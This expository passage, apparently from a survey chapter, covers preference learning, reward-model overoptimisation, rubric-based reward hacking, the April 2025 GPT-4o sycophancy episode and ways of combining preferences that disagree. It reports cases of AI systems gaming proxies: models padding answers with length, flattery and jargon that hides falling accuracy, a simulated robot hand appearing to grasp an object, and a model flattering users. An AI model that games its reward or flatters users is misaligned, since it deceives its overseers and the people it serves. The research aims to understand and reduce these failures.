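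Viewing time and stated satisfaction can also rise together. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that was trained partly on answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" In a week-long live test on two parts of the service, the share of satisfied answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 per cent, and watch time rose by 0.6 and 0.5 per cent. The question appeared during the video, only after the viewer had watched seven seconds or half of it. It could therefore miss people who left at once and could not measure regret at the end of an evening. In the two-selves model, the impulsive self may have given some of the answers.

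What people watch also depends on what a feed offers them. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a browser extension that asks people about their preferences as they scroll through YouTube Shorts and adjusts the feed to match. A comparison group could also state preferences and adjust the feed, but had to do so without being asked. After ten days, 49.3 per cent of the videos in the first group's feeds were ones they wanted to see, against 20.3 per cent in the comparison group. Those videos took up 58.7 per cent of the first group's watch time and 21.0 per cent of the comparison group's. The study had only 15 participants, so the exact figures mean little. Someone who saw only what the comparison group watched might have concluded that they preferred the videos that took up the other 79 per cent of their watch time, when their feeds had offered them little else.

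### Asking for facts and asking for a verdict

Careful, honest answers can also mislead if a developer uses them to answer a different question. Suppose a lender has a rule against applicants with gaps in their employment. It could ask clerks whether each file shows a gap and let software apply the rule, or it could ask them whether the applicant breaks the rule. Logically, the results should be the same, but a clerk who sees three weeks between two jobs may tick the box for a gap and still say the applicant hasn't broken the rule.

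Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether people answer the two questions differently. They invented a dress code, a school meals policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule they collected 2,000 photographs or short texts, and 20 people judged every item in each of two conditions:

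- In the factual condition, people said whether each of the three features was present. They did not see the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a person had marked at least one feature.
- In the verdict condition, people read the rule and said whether the item broke it. They then marked the features that justified their answer.

The factual condition produced more violations for all four rules. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. (Zewe's MIT News article, *Study*, gives a range of 8 to 20 per cent, but that refers to the average size of the difference in either direction, which the paper puts at roughly 10 to 20.) The two conditions gave significantly different results for 37.8 per cent of the meal photographs, and for 63 per cent of those that people in the factual condition disagreed about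 most.

Borderline cases alone can't explain the gap. If people only disagreed about what counts as a large dog, the same proportion should call a dog large in both conditions. Balagopalan and colleagues tested other explanations too. The gap remained when they told people in the factual condition about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke it, had no significant effect, and neither did asking for the reasons before the verdict.

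One proposed explanation is that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. A person might lose their dog because of a wrong verdict, whereas a wrong factual label only misdescribes a photograph. If so, people treat a false accusation as worse than a missed violation when they give verdicts, but treat the two mistakes as equal when they describe facts. The study did not test this explanation directly.

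### How factual labels make a model harsher

Suppose 11 of 20 people mark a banned feature in a photograph of a dog, but only 8 of another 20 say that the dog breaks the rule. A developer who labels the photograph by majority vote on the factual question will train the model to call it a violation. The training data won't show that most people would let the dog stay. Training makes the model match the factual labels more closely, so more data of the same kind would only make it better at applying a standard that people don't use when they judge violations themselves.

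Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on both sets of labels and compared the models' predictions with people's verdicts on new items. For all four rules, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people saw none. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20 to 40 per cent noise to the labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. They found the same tendency towards harsher predictions when they used a larger, existing collection of online comments.

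The participants were online workers judging invented rules, and experienced inspectors or loan officers might behave differently. The comparison also treats people's verdicts as the correct answers. A lender might object that it wants only the facts because its clerks give the benefit of the doubt mainly to applicants who remind them of themselves. Balagopalan and colleagues respond that factual labels can be biased too, as when a court uses arrests to measure reoffending. They recommend collecting verdicts under conditions that limit bias, which would cost more than reusing old labels.

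### What people reward when they rate chatbots

When people rate a chatbot's answers, they at least give a direct opinion of what they have read, but that opinion may depend on features nobody asked them about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied this using 29,347 chatbot answers rated by 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset. Before talking to any chatbot, the participants had said how important seven qualities were to them, including factuality, safety, creativity and helpfulness.

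The researchers compared answers to the same message from the same person, and adjusted for which chatbot wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how much the rating changed, on a 100-point scale, when a feature increased by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same.

| Feature of the answer | Quality in the survey it was meant to measure | Change in rating |
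|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.6 |
| Similarity in meaning to the user's message | Helpfulness | +3.7 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.1 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.9 |
| Absence of defects such as repetition | Coherence | +1.6 |
| Warnings and caveats | Safety | +0.1 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey never asked about it. This doesn't prove that people like length for its own sake, because longer answers may contain more useful information. Participants tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, but the study didn't independently check whether they were more accurate. Chen and his co-authors cite earlier research in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were, and people also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A rating can combine a real benefit with a false impression,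 and we can't tell from the rating alone how much of each it reflects.

### When stated priorities matched the ratings

At first, participants' stated priorities seemed to have little to do with their ratings. People who said a quality was especially important to them did not give noticeably more credit to answers that scored higher on the matching text measure. The average effect was 0.09 rating points (standard error 0.08).

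The measures may be the problem. The researchers measured how factual and informative an answer was by counting its numbers and capitalised words, but someone who cares about accuracy has no particular reason to prefer an answer with many capitalised words.

People's priorities did match their ratings when Chen and colleagues used other people's impressions of the chatbots instead. For each chatbot, they calculated how factual, creative or safe other participants had found its answers on average. People who ranked creativity highly tended to give higher ratings to the chatbots that others found creative. Across the seven qualities, the average effect was 0.93 points, compared with 0.08 for the text measures in the same type of analysis. The effect disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality. Part of the improvement may come from averaging many people's impressions,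 which removes noise that remains when measuring a single answer.

Participants who had written in their feedback that they wanted shorter answers gave less weight to length in their other conversations, including later ones, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. How people ranked the seven general qualities did not predict how much weight they gave to length. A developer who wants to know how long answers should be would therefore do better to ask about length than about how much people value helpfulness.

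### Why personal information added so little

Chen and colleagues also tested whether knowing more about a person helps predict which of two answers that person will rate higher. A model of the average participant predicted 65.8 per cent of pairs correctly. The most useful personal information, such as a person's written feedback on other conversations, added 0.13 percentage points. A better model of the average participant, with no personal information, added 1.11 points. Stated priorities brought no detectable improvement, and adding demographic details and experience with chatbots made the predictions worse.

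People do not all want the same thing. The weight they gave to length averaged 0.23 on a standardised scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those weights follow a bell curve, about 9 per cent of people prefer shorter answers when everything else is equal. But half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, which is too few to identify those people. When the researchers split each person's conversations in two and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates were almost uncorrelated.

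The small gain therefore shows that a short history reveals little about an individual. Longer histories or newer chatbots might reveal more, since PRISM dates from late 2023 and limited the length of answers.

### Statements can mislead too

Defenders of behavioural data can reply that what people say is no more reliable than what they do. People may claim to want serious news because it makes them look good. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes one way to reduce this problem. In that study, young adults whose behaviour didn't match their stated preferences designed a news feed for a fictional person with particular values, which put less pressure on them to look good.

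People may also have no clear idea of what they want from a feed, or form a preference only when someone asks. Barua and colleagues point out that wishes change and that people forget the settings they once chose. In the Compass study, people who received prompts revised their stated preferences an average of 11.5 times in ten days. Those who had to remember to do it averaged 0.14 revisions, so their settings could easily have gone out of date.

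Giving people what they say they want can also have side effects. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by stated preference, the feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. Users may have sincerely wanted this feed, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped that asking people what they want would expose them to opposing views. The method had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have included polite tweets from the other side. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side.

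Direct statements of what people want are also scarce. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5 per cent of video views, and fewer than 2 per cent of those viewers respond, so the company gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. Those who respond may also differ from everyone else. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes a workshop of 18 experts, most of them from large platforms. They saw great unused potential in signals such as surveys, but named the quantity and quality of the data among the main barriers to using them.

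Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform use the few survey answers it has to help interpret its viewing data. It could ask people after a session whether it was worth their time, and see how the answers change with session length. In the earlier example with p at 0.9, the average net benefit is 1 whether a session is short or long, so more viewing time does not indicate more benefit. With p at 0.5, longer sessions consist mostly of items the user wanted, and the benefit rises with length. If p were higher than q, the benefit would fall once sessions passed a certain length.

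The platform could also ask people how much they had meant to watch. If they meant to watch 10 items and watched 19, the nine extra items suggest that p is about 0.9. But the platform shouldn't simply minimize this difference, because someone who never opens the app watches nothing unwanted but also gets nothing from the platform.

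## What happens when a learned proxy is optimised

Ratings, labels and viewing times can misrepresent what people want even before anyone trains a system on them. Optimisation makes the problem worse because an optimiser selects whatever scores highest, including options with mistakenly high scores. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Overoptimisation, which many researchers also call reward hacking, means optimising a proxy so far that the thing it stands for gets worse.

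### Right 999 times in 1,000

Suppose a lender has 1,000 drafts of a refusal letter and wants to send the one applicants would find most considerate. The drafts' true values are evenly spaced from 0 to 100. A reward model scores 999 of them correctly but gives the worst draft, worth 0, a score of 101.

The average error is 101 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. The model also ranks 99.8 per cent of all pairs of drafts correctly, because it misranks only the 999 pairs that include the worst draft. It would pass almost any test of accuracy. But a lender that sends the highest-scoring draft will send the worst letter, with a regret of 100 points. Picking a draft at random would give an average regret of only 50.

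A lender gets better results when it searches less. Best-of-n selection draws n options at random and keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows the average result for this reward model.

| Drafts drawn | Reward model's score for the chosen draft | True value of the chosen draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 91 | 90 |
| 30 | 97 | 94 |
| 100 | 99 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 37 |

The score keeps rising with more drafts, but the true value peaks at about 30. Further drafts hardly improve the best letter in the draw, but they raise the chance of including the worst letter from 3 per cent at 30 drafts to 63 per cent at 1,000.

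### How small the error would have to be

A short calculation shows what average error can guarantee. Let r be an option's true value and m the model's score for it. If x is the best option and y is the one the model ranks top, the regret is

r(x) − r(y) = (r(x) − m(x)) + (m(x) − m(y)) + (m(y) − r(y))

The middle bracket can't be positive, because y has the highest score. The regret is therefore at most the error on x plus the error on y. If every option makes up at least a share d of the data, those two errors add at least d times their sum to the average error, ε. It follows that

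regret ≤ ε ÷ d

With 1,000 equally common drafts and an average error of 0.101, the regret could be as high as 101, so the regret in the example is within a point of the worst case. To guarantee a regret below 5, the lender would need an average error below 0.005.

If the data cover every option, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But whatever average error a developer accepts, some data distributions include a bad option so rarely that a disastrous mistake about it barely affects the average. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that both results also hold for systems that take many actions in sequence. The guarantee is of little use for chatbots, which can give far more answers than any dataset could cover.

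The harm done by a hidden mistake also depends on the optimiser. Developers usually train language models with policy gradient methods, which learn mostly from answers the model already tends to give. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model with a single prompt that scoring an answer wrongly has a negligible effect if the model almost never gives it. How rare the answer must be depends on the length of training, with the maximum probability shrinking exponentially as training gets longer. Some errors even help, because training can stall on a mediocre answer that the model gives often, and scoring that answer too low pushes the model towards better ones.

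### Which errors do the damage

Some errors in a proxy are harmless however hard a system optimises it. For example, adding a constant to every score doesn't change which answers best-of-n selection picks, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out.

Random noise in a proxy mostly makes the system improve less than its score suggests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, where both follow a bell curve. The share of any gain in the score that is real equals the variance of true quality divided by the total variance, so optimising this score never makes the system worse. If true quality has a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, 80 per cent of the gain is real.

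Systematic bias in a proxy is more dangerous than random noise. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI grader's score as the sum of true quality, noise and biases, such as a bias towards long or flattering answers. A model trained on those scores can keep raising them by adding length or flattery, even when it can no longer improve the answers.

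### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy can measure some things perfectly and still do harm by omitting others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that optimising such a proxy eventually makes people worse off than any level one cares to name, if six conditions hold:

1. People care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each.
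2. The proxy rewards some of these attributes and omits at least one.
3. Resources are limited, and reducing one attribute frees resources for another.
4. The optimiser keeps pushing the proxy towards its highest possible value.
5. Any change, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable.
6. At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

The argument starts with any chosen level of well-being, however low. The fifth condition ensures that, among all possible states of the world at or above that level, one has the highest proxy value. From that state, the optimiser can reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy rewards. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state at or above the chosen level, so it must be below that level. An optimiser that keeps increasing the proxy value will therefore end up below it too.

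The resource constraint is essential. If a considerate refusal letter uses none of the lender's resources, an optimiser gains nothing by making it ruder. But if staff have a fixed number of hours and the proxy counts only the applications they process, every minute spent explaining a refusal lowers the proxy. The sixth condition matters too. Staff can't spend less than zero minutes on explanations, which limits the damage from cutting them, but unaffordable debt can harm a household much more.

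The paper's example is a website that recommends content. People care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with 2 units of each of those and 6.8 of each of the others, a total of 17.6. As the optimiser moves resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, with 5 units of each quantity, and then falls to 14.1, with no diversity or well-being left. The paper presents the example as meeting the theorem's conditions, but the loss stops there, because the square of a negative number is positive and pushing diversity below zero would therefore use up resources instead of freeing them.

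### Remedies that work in theory

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain if the system keeps every attribute the proxy omits exactly as it was. But it is hard to see how a system could hold constant many attributes that nobody has written down.

Another remedy is for a person to update the proxy at regular intervals. This can't help if the system might ruin an omitted attribute for a trivial gain, in which case the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The researchers therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only when that frees resources for the proxy. The person builds each proxy from the attributes that currently matter most to them per unit of resource. Small improvements in the proxy then make the person better off, and they choose a new proxy before the system has moved too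 far. The system must change the world slowly enough for the person to keep up and must not interfere with the updates.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if people's preferences and the resource constraint have a suitable shape. At each step, the proxy includes the attributes that matter most and least per unit of resource, and the system holds the rest constant.

All of these results assume that the person knows how much each attribute currently matters to them. Someone whose preferences are tacit, or form only when a question comes up, may not be able to supply that information.

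### How much a safe proxy would need to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences a fixed proxy would need if a very capable system were to optimise it safely. They consider proxies that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. Their lower bound is

information ≥ D ÷ q

Here q is the highest average chance that a capable system could bring about any one specific outcome, and D grows as good outcomes become rarer. If an acceptable result is worth at least 0.5, and optimising an arbitrary objective would typically produce a result worth about 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. If q is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits of information about what people want. Each pairwise comparison supplies at most one bit, so this requires at least 2.3 million comparisons.

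The bound assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, but reward models are useful because they generalise from the cases people have judged. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argue that generalisation is unlikely to help much. Their argument relies on a system that can reach one outcome in a group being able to reach them all. If a system could usually find some attainable outcome in a broad group of good ones, the requirement would be far smaller.

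They also prove that limited optimisation can help even when the proxy contains very little information. In their model, a system that acts at random lacks the skill to do great harm, and one that optimises a little can produce better outcomes.

### A robot hand and a set of curves

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example. People trained simulated robots by comparing pairs of short video clips, and about 900 comparisons were enough to teach one robot to do a backflip. But a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

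Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, whose judgements are expensive. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used 90,000 of its judgements on pairs of answers to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

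The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the system's answers have moved from those of the original model. The score peaks when d = α ÷ (2β). The researchers chose the formula using draws of up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on draws of up to 60,000, where it made accurate predictions.

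Larger proxy models and more data delayed or reduced the decline, but the proxies learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger language models overoptimised about as much as smaller ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

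### Overoptimisation in 2026

Many developers now train language models by having another AI model grade their outputs against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A rubric is easy to inspect, but it can omit tacit preferences, and the grader can misapply it.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions using a cheap grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger AI grader, which cost 20 times as much, scored the models' answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the stronger grader's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240. By step 600 it had dropped to about 28 per cent, while the cheap grader's score had risen to 72 per cent. On the science questions, the stronger grader's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent.

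Yang and colleagues rely on how the graders' scores change over time, because a gap at any one time could mean only that one grader is more generous. A constant difference in generosity can't make one score rise while the other falls.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated a grader's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They measured mistakes by calculating what share of the criteria the grader had newly marked as satisfied were rejected by all three of a set of leading AI models. With a weak grader, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent across the two fields, with no upward trend.

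But the strong grader couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. The three AI judges compared answers from the trained medical model with those from the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

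The rubrics put about 90 per cent of their weight on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent on correctness or things to avoid, so the model probably learned to add more material, some of it wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, because they didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance. The judges were AI models, although they agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other.

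*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal-reasoning experiment with an objective measure of success. After a model was trained on a proxy reward, its accuracy on 320 test cases fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 cases wrong that it had previously got right, and improved on only 4. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, which could make the decline harder for a reader to notice.

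### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

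OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller account. The company trains its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

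This was an early assessment, and OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. Its share of the blame is therefore uncertain.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to decide on release measured sycophancy. It also did well in a trial with a small number of users. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which overlap with the signal that OpenAI had just added to training, so a model that had learned to earn approval would tend to pass. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial liked it.

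On the Sunday after the release, the company changed the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, give hands-on testing more weight and add an optional trial phase for users who want to give feedback. Problems with personality, reliability or deception would be able to block a release even if its metrics looked good.

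### Staying close to a baseline

The most common defence is to limit how far optimisation can move a system from a baseline, such as the original language model or ordinary human behaviour. The reasoning is that the proxy was a good guide to the baseline's behaviour, and may stop being one elsewhere. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a version of this. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of c across the baseline's behaviour, then

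true gain ≥ (1 ÷ c) × (proxy gain − √((1 − c²) × χ²))

Gains are measured relative to the baseline, in standard deviations. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new system has moved from the baseline, and it grows quickly when the system does things that were rare under the baseline. Suppose c is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the formula guarantees only that the true result is no more than 0.25 below the baseline. The theorem does not apply if the system does something the baseline never did.

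Laidlaw and colleagues tested several limits in simulations. In one simulation, self-driving cars had to keep average traffic speed high, as a proxy for short journeys. Without a limit, they blocked the ramps onto the motorway, so traffic already on it moved freely while everyone else waited. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The usual limit applies a KL penalty to the system's choice of action in each situation. The new limit applies a χ² penalty that also accounts for which situations the system gets into.

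| Task | Baseline | No limit | Usual limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Both limits prevented the worst results. The new limit worked much better for insulin, where slightly lower doses at each step can together cause dangerous glucose levels, but the difference for chatbots was small. The results also somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers report the best strength they found for each limit. They identified it using the true reward, which the simulations supplied but a developer wouldn't have.

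Gao and colleagues had less success with the usual penalty. In their experiments it worked like stopping the training early, and it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model. A model can also get worse while staying close to the original. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 test cases fell from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45, when the KL divergence was still only about 0.007.

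Developers can also stop training when quality peaks, if they can detect the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a measure that needs no outside grader, which compares how likely the model is to give the same answers with and without the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the three AI judges' score. The training grader's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it did not show when quality peaked.

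### Ensembles, fresh feedback and more data

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores a developer combines, for instance by taking the lowest. Combining scores makes it harder for a system to exploit a mistake that only one model makes, but it doesn't help with mistakes the models share. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites research by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

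Yang and colleagues tested a way to get a similar effect with fewer resources. At each training step they ignored a random 30 or 50 per cent of the rubric's criteria, so that no single trick would raise the model's reward every time. On the science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger grader still fell after its peak, but by 18.0 and 16.4 points respectively, instead of 21.5. The benefit was smaller on the medical questions, where ignoring half of the criteria didn't help the smallest model at all.

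A system's behaviour changes during training, but its reward model was trained only on the old behaviour. Developers can address this by having people judge the new answers and retraining the reward model on those judgements. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimisation, but the improvement shrinks with each round.

More data also helps, though slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters, and measured the best result each could achieve before overoptimisation set in. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly with

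√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence from the original model. If the gain followed this formula exactly, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per cent. It also follows that K should grow with log M. A smaller K wastes some of what the data could support, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

The measured gains fit this pattern closely, but for the smallest reward models they fit a plain logarithm about equally well. The experiments clearly rule out gains proportional to the amount of data or to its square root. They don't show how well the formula works with human judgements, which can contain mistakes that more data of the same kind would repeat. For example, the evaluators of the robot hand needed a better view of the object, which more clips from the same camera would not have given them.

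## Learning from people who disagree

Collecting more comparisons does not settle what a system should optimise if the people making them want different things. The students who judged COMPAS defendants asked for very different constraints, and borrowers and chatbot users disagree too. A system that makes one decision for everyone has to combine their preferences by some rule, and different rules can give different answers.

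Suppose a lender must notify all refused applicants the same way, either by a text message the same day or by a letter a few days later that explains the reasons. Of 100 applicants, 60 slightly prefer the text, so the text is worth 1 to them and the letter is worth 0. The other 40 need the reasons to put their finances in order, so the letter is worth 5 to them and the text is worth 0. The text wins a vote by 60 to 40, but the average value is 0.6 for the text and 2.0 for the letter.

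If applicants report only which option they prefer, the lender can't tell how much they care. It sees 60 choices of A and 40 of B, and it would see the same if B were worth only 1 to each of the 40 applicants who prefer it. In that case, A would have the higher average value, 0.6 against 0.4.

Averaging isn't neutral either, because it treats one person's 5 and another person's 1 as being on the same scale. Choices don't reveal the scale of even one person's values.

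A reward model combines people's preferences by some rule, even if its developers never chose one. If it trains on these 100 answers, it will score A about 0.41 higher than B, because that gap corresponds to people choosing A 60 per cent of the time. It would learn the same scores from 100 applicants who were all nearly indifferent. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that such a model represents a "mythical user". Training also usually gives each answer equal weight, so people who give more answers have more influence. For example, Stanford's teaching slides describe an assistant trained on past peer reviews, which would learn mostly from senior researchers because they write more reviews.

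### Why preference learning works like a Borda count

Hidden context is anything that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model, such as a rater's identity or the instructions the rater received. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins, averaged over the options it could face. With three or more options, this is no longer a simple majority vote.

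This follows from the logarithmic loss, which is lowest when the model predicts as many wins for each option as it has in the data. Raising an option's score raises its predicted wins, so an option with more wins must end up with a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often.

A third option, C, is the same letter sent a month later. Everyone prefers B to C. The 60 put C last, while the 40 would rather have a late letter than a text message.

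| Option | Share who prefer it to A | Share who prefer it to B | Share who prefer it to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (text message) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (letter) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (late letter) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although 60 applicants still prefer A to B and nobody's first choice is C. B also has the higher average value, but this is a coincidence, because the table would be the same if the 40 cared only a little, and then both the majority and the average would favour A. If C were replaced by a slightly later text message that everyone ranked just below A, A would win with an average of 80 per cent. The developer can therefore change the winner by changing which options people compare.

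Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60 claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win.

Preference learning ranks options by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each. It can fail to do so when a minority has a strong need for one option. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. They also prove that no method can always recover the average values from people's comparisons of options, even with unlimited data. But they warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if it means catering to the people with the most extreme ones.

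They suggest training the reward model to output a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where hidden context matters. They tested this on data in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. A model that used the low end of each answer's range did so 13 per cent of the time, but was 2 percentage points less accurate at rating helpfulness.

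### How far the average can fall short

Gölz and colleagues use distortion to measure how much average value a method can lose by relying on comparisons. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. In the lender's example, choosing A over B gives a ratio of 2.0 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3.

They assume that people follow the noisy-choice formula. Under this formula, people make more mistakes when they care less, so their choices give a learning method some information about how strong their preferences are. With β at 1, the 60 applicants would choose A 73 per cent of the time and the 40 would choose B 99 per cent of the time. A would then lose to B, with only 44 per cent of all comparisons. But once β exceeds about 1.6, A wins again, because the more reliably people choose what they prefer, the less their choices reveal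 about how much they care.

In the paper, all values lie between 0 and 1. If people would pick the worst possible option over the best 1 per cent of the time, β is about 4.6. The bounds use the quantity

D = (β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.34 when β is 4.6.

| Method | Distortion if the system may give any answer | Distortion if it must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
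| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Standard reward-model training | More than D, and at least about β when β is large; at most D² | Can grow exponentially with β |

The bound in the first row holds no matter how many people answer. Suppose about 19 per cent of people value one option at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value that option at 0 and all others at 0.1. With β at 4.6, the minority nearly always picks its favourite and the majority often makes mistakes, so every comparison splits evenly. The minority's favourite has an average value of 0.187, against 0.081 for the others, but no method can do better than guessing which option it is. If each person makes several comparisons, a method might detect the minority from patterns in individual answers. The bound then applies only to methods that rarely choose an option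 that loses to every other option. Both methods in the table meet this condition.

Nash learning does without scores. It looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other permitted mix, including the one with the highest average value. With β at 4.6, the chance that someone prefers x to y exceeds one half by at most 1.149 times the value of x minus 0.49 times the value of y. If N is the average value of the Nash mix and O is the best possible average, it follows that

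0 ≤ 1.149 × N − 0.49 × O, so O ÷ N ≤ 2.34

In the worst case, people therefore get about 43 per cent of the best average value. For standard training that doesn't limit how far the model can move, D² is 5.5, so people are guaranteed only 18 per cent.

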